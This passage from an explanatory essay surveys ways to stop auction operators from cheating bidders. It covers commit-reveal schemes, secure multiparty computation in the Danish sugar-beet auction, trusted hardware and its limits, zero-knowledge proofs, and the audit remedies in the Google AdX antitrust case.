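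Before the deadline, the auctioneer sees who is bidding and when, but it sees the amounts only afterwards. Suppose the bids are 10 and 6. Once the auctioneer has seen them, it can't invent a rival bid of 9.90, as in the work on credible auctions, because none of the published strings matches it. But it could plant strings for bids of 7, 8, 9 and 11 under false names before the deadline. After the real bidders open their bids, it opens the first three and leaves the 11 unopened, so the winner pays 9 instead of 6. To prevent this, the rules can require a deposit with every string, which the bidder forfeits by not opening the bid. Here the deposit would have to be more than 3, and the forfeited money must not go to the auctioneer.

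The Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for blockchain addresses, opened in 2017 with an auction of this type. Bidding took three days and opening the bids took two more. Anyone who forgot to open a bid lost nearly the whole deposit. In 2019, the service switched to a fixed yearly fee but kept a commitment step so that nobody could see a request in the public queue and register the name first. The buyer commits, waits at least a minute and then reveals the name.

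A one-minute wait is acceptable for a name that lasts a year, but an ad exchange has only a fraction of a second while a web page loads, and an extra round of messages would take up much of that time. Google estimated in court filings that its exchange technology handles 55 million requests a second, so even a small extra step per request adds up.

Commitments would have stopped Last Look, which depended on reading a bid in time to respond. They wouldn't stop payoff poisoning, because a marketplace would still know every firm's output before it reported anyone's revenue.

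Whether participants could catch a false report depends on how the operator calculates payoffs. In an auction with published bids, every bidder can work out the price. But when payoffs depend on something that only the operator measures, such as how many people clicked on an ad, publishing the bids doesn't help participants catch a false report. It also makes it easier for rivals to agree to keep prices low, because they can see one another's past bids.

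### Keeping the operator from seeing at all

Danish sugar-beet farmers have used a stronger method. Danisco, the only company that processed their beets, needed an auction in which about 1,200 farmers could trade the right to grow them. The farmers didn't want Danisco to see their bids, which would show how profitable each farm was. So in January 2008, Danisco, the farmers' association and a group of researchers ran the auction jointly. Each bid reached them as encrypted pieces that were meaningless separately, and their computers calculated the market price without putting any bid back together.

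A simplified version with sums shows how this is possible. One farmer splits 10 into 4, 9 and −3, another splits 6 into 1, −2 and 7, and each gives one piece to each party. Each party adds its two pieces, which gives 5, 7 and 4. These add up to the correct total, 16, although no party has seen either farmer's number. Finding a market price also requires comparisons, which are slower than sums. The actual calculation took about half an hour, and farmers traded about 25,000 tonnes of growing rights.

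This method also makes the price harder to falsify, because Danisco didn't calculate it alone. The protection fails if two of the parties pool their pieces. Taking half an hour to calculate the price is fine for an annual market but too slow for one that clears every second.

Encrypted transaction queues use a similar division of trust. A trader encrypts a transaction with a key that several keyholders share. The network fixes the sequence of transactions before enough keyholders cooperate to decrypt them. Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain related to Ethereum, has offered such a queue since 2024. Observers can still see that someone has sent an encrypted transaction and how large the message is, and enough keyholders acting together could read it early.

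Trusted hardware is much faster. The operator runs the auction inside a protected part of a processor, which keeps the data encrypted in memory and produces a signed statement of which program is running. Participants can check the statement before they send their bids. But the operator has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses this access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The researchers showed that it could expose confidential transactions on BuilderNet, a service that uses trusted hardware to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. Such hardware therefore gives better protection against intruders and curious employees than against a determined operator.

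A zero-knowledge proof addresses false payoffs directly by letting an operator prove that it calculated a result correctly from committed bids without revealing the bids. This suits a short formula such as an auction rule. Schroeder de Witt notes that such proofs don't yet scale to the largest AI models, so they would help little on a platform where a large model decides what each agent receives. A proof also can't show that the operator's measurements, such as its count of clicks, were accurate.

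### Checking the operator afterwards

Outside audits let the operator keep its full view and try to make misuse visible. The remedies in the Virginia case are a large test of this approach. In September 2026, Brinkema rejected the government's request that Google sell AdX. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her view that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify a forced sale. She banned Last Look and ordered Google to give websites much more information. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, websites will be able to get data on losing bids and a file for each ad listing the prices considered, any adjustments and why the winner won. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code. The judgment will last six years, starting 60 days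 after the court enters it.

A file of this kind would have made Last Look easier to spot, since a website could see AdX repeatedly beating the best rival bid by a small amount. It might not reveal something like Bernanke. A website whose file showed bids of $18 and $1 would have no reason to doubt them if Google had altered them before they reached its software. An advertiser that had bid $7.06 would know the $18 was false, but it doesn't receive the website's file. The monitor could compare the website's file with the advertiser's record, or look for the alteration in the source code.

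The auditor doesn't have to check every auction. At Google's estimated rate, a random sample of one request in a million would be about 4.75 million requests a day. But the original bids have to come from the bidders, because an operator that altered a bid could also alter its record of that bid. The bidders could send the auditor a commitment to each bid as they make it, and open only the commitments that the auditor selects.

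Participants can also compare records without an auditor, as the poker players did. They had two advantages over advertisers, since they could collect records from many players and a cheat who won too often stood out. In an auction, the loser who bid 6 can expose an invented bid of 9.90 only if nearly all the other bidders also share their bids, because any bidder who didn't share might have made it. Competition law also discourages rival companies from exchanging their bids, which is a good reason to give the records to a neutral party.

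An operator can also change its methods faster than a court can describe them. Google introduced a version of Bernanke called Alchemist in September 2019, the year AdX moved to first-price auctions. Lowering the second bid, as Bernanke had done, is pointless in a first-price auction, but the programme continued in another form. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that European regulators, who fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025, concluded that it had repeatedly modified its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Google is challenging that decision in court. Alan Chapell, a privacy expert cited in Digiday's *Google's ad tech remedies decoded*, expects the same under the American remedies, with Google making narrow promises about old tactics while it invents new ones.

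Penalties deter an operator only if it expects to be caught. ITG paid an $18 million fine and gave up the $2.1 million the desk had taken in, plus interest, for a total of about ten times the desk's takings. An operator that thought its chance of being caught was below one in ten, and didn't care about its reputation, would still expect to profit from the same scheme.

The Virginia remedies also apply only to display ads on the open web, leaving out video, audio and privately negotiated deals, according to AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late*. A publishing executive told AdExchanger that the industry was already talking about AI agents buying and selling ads.
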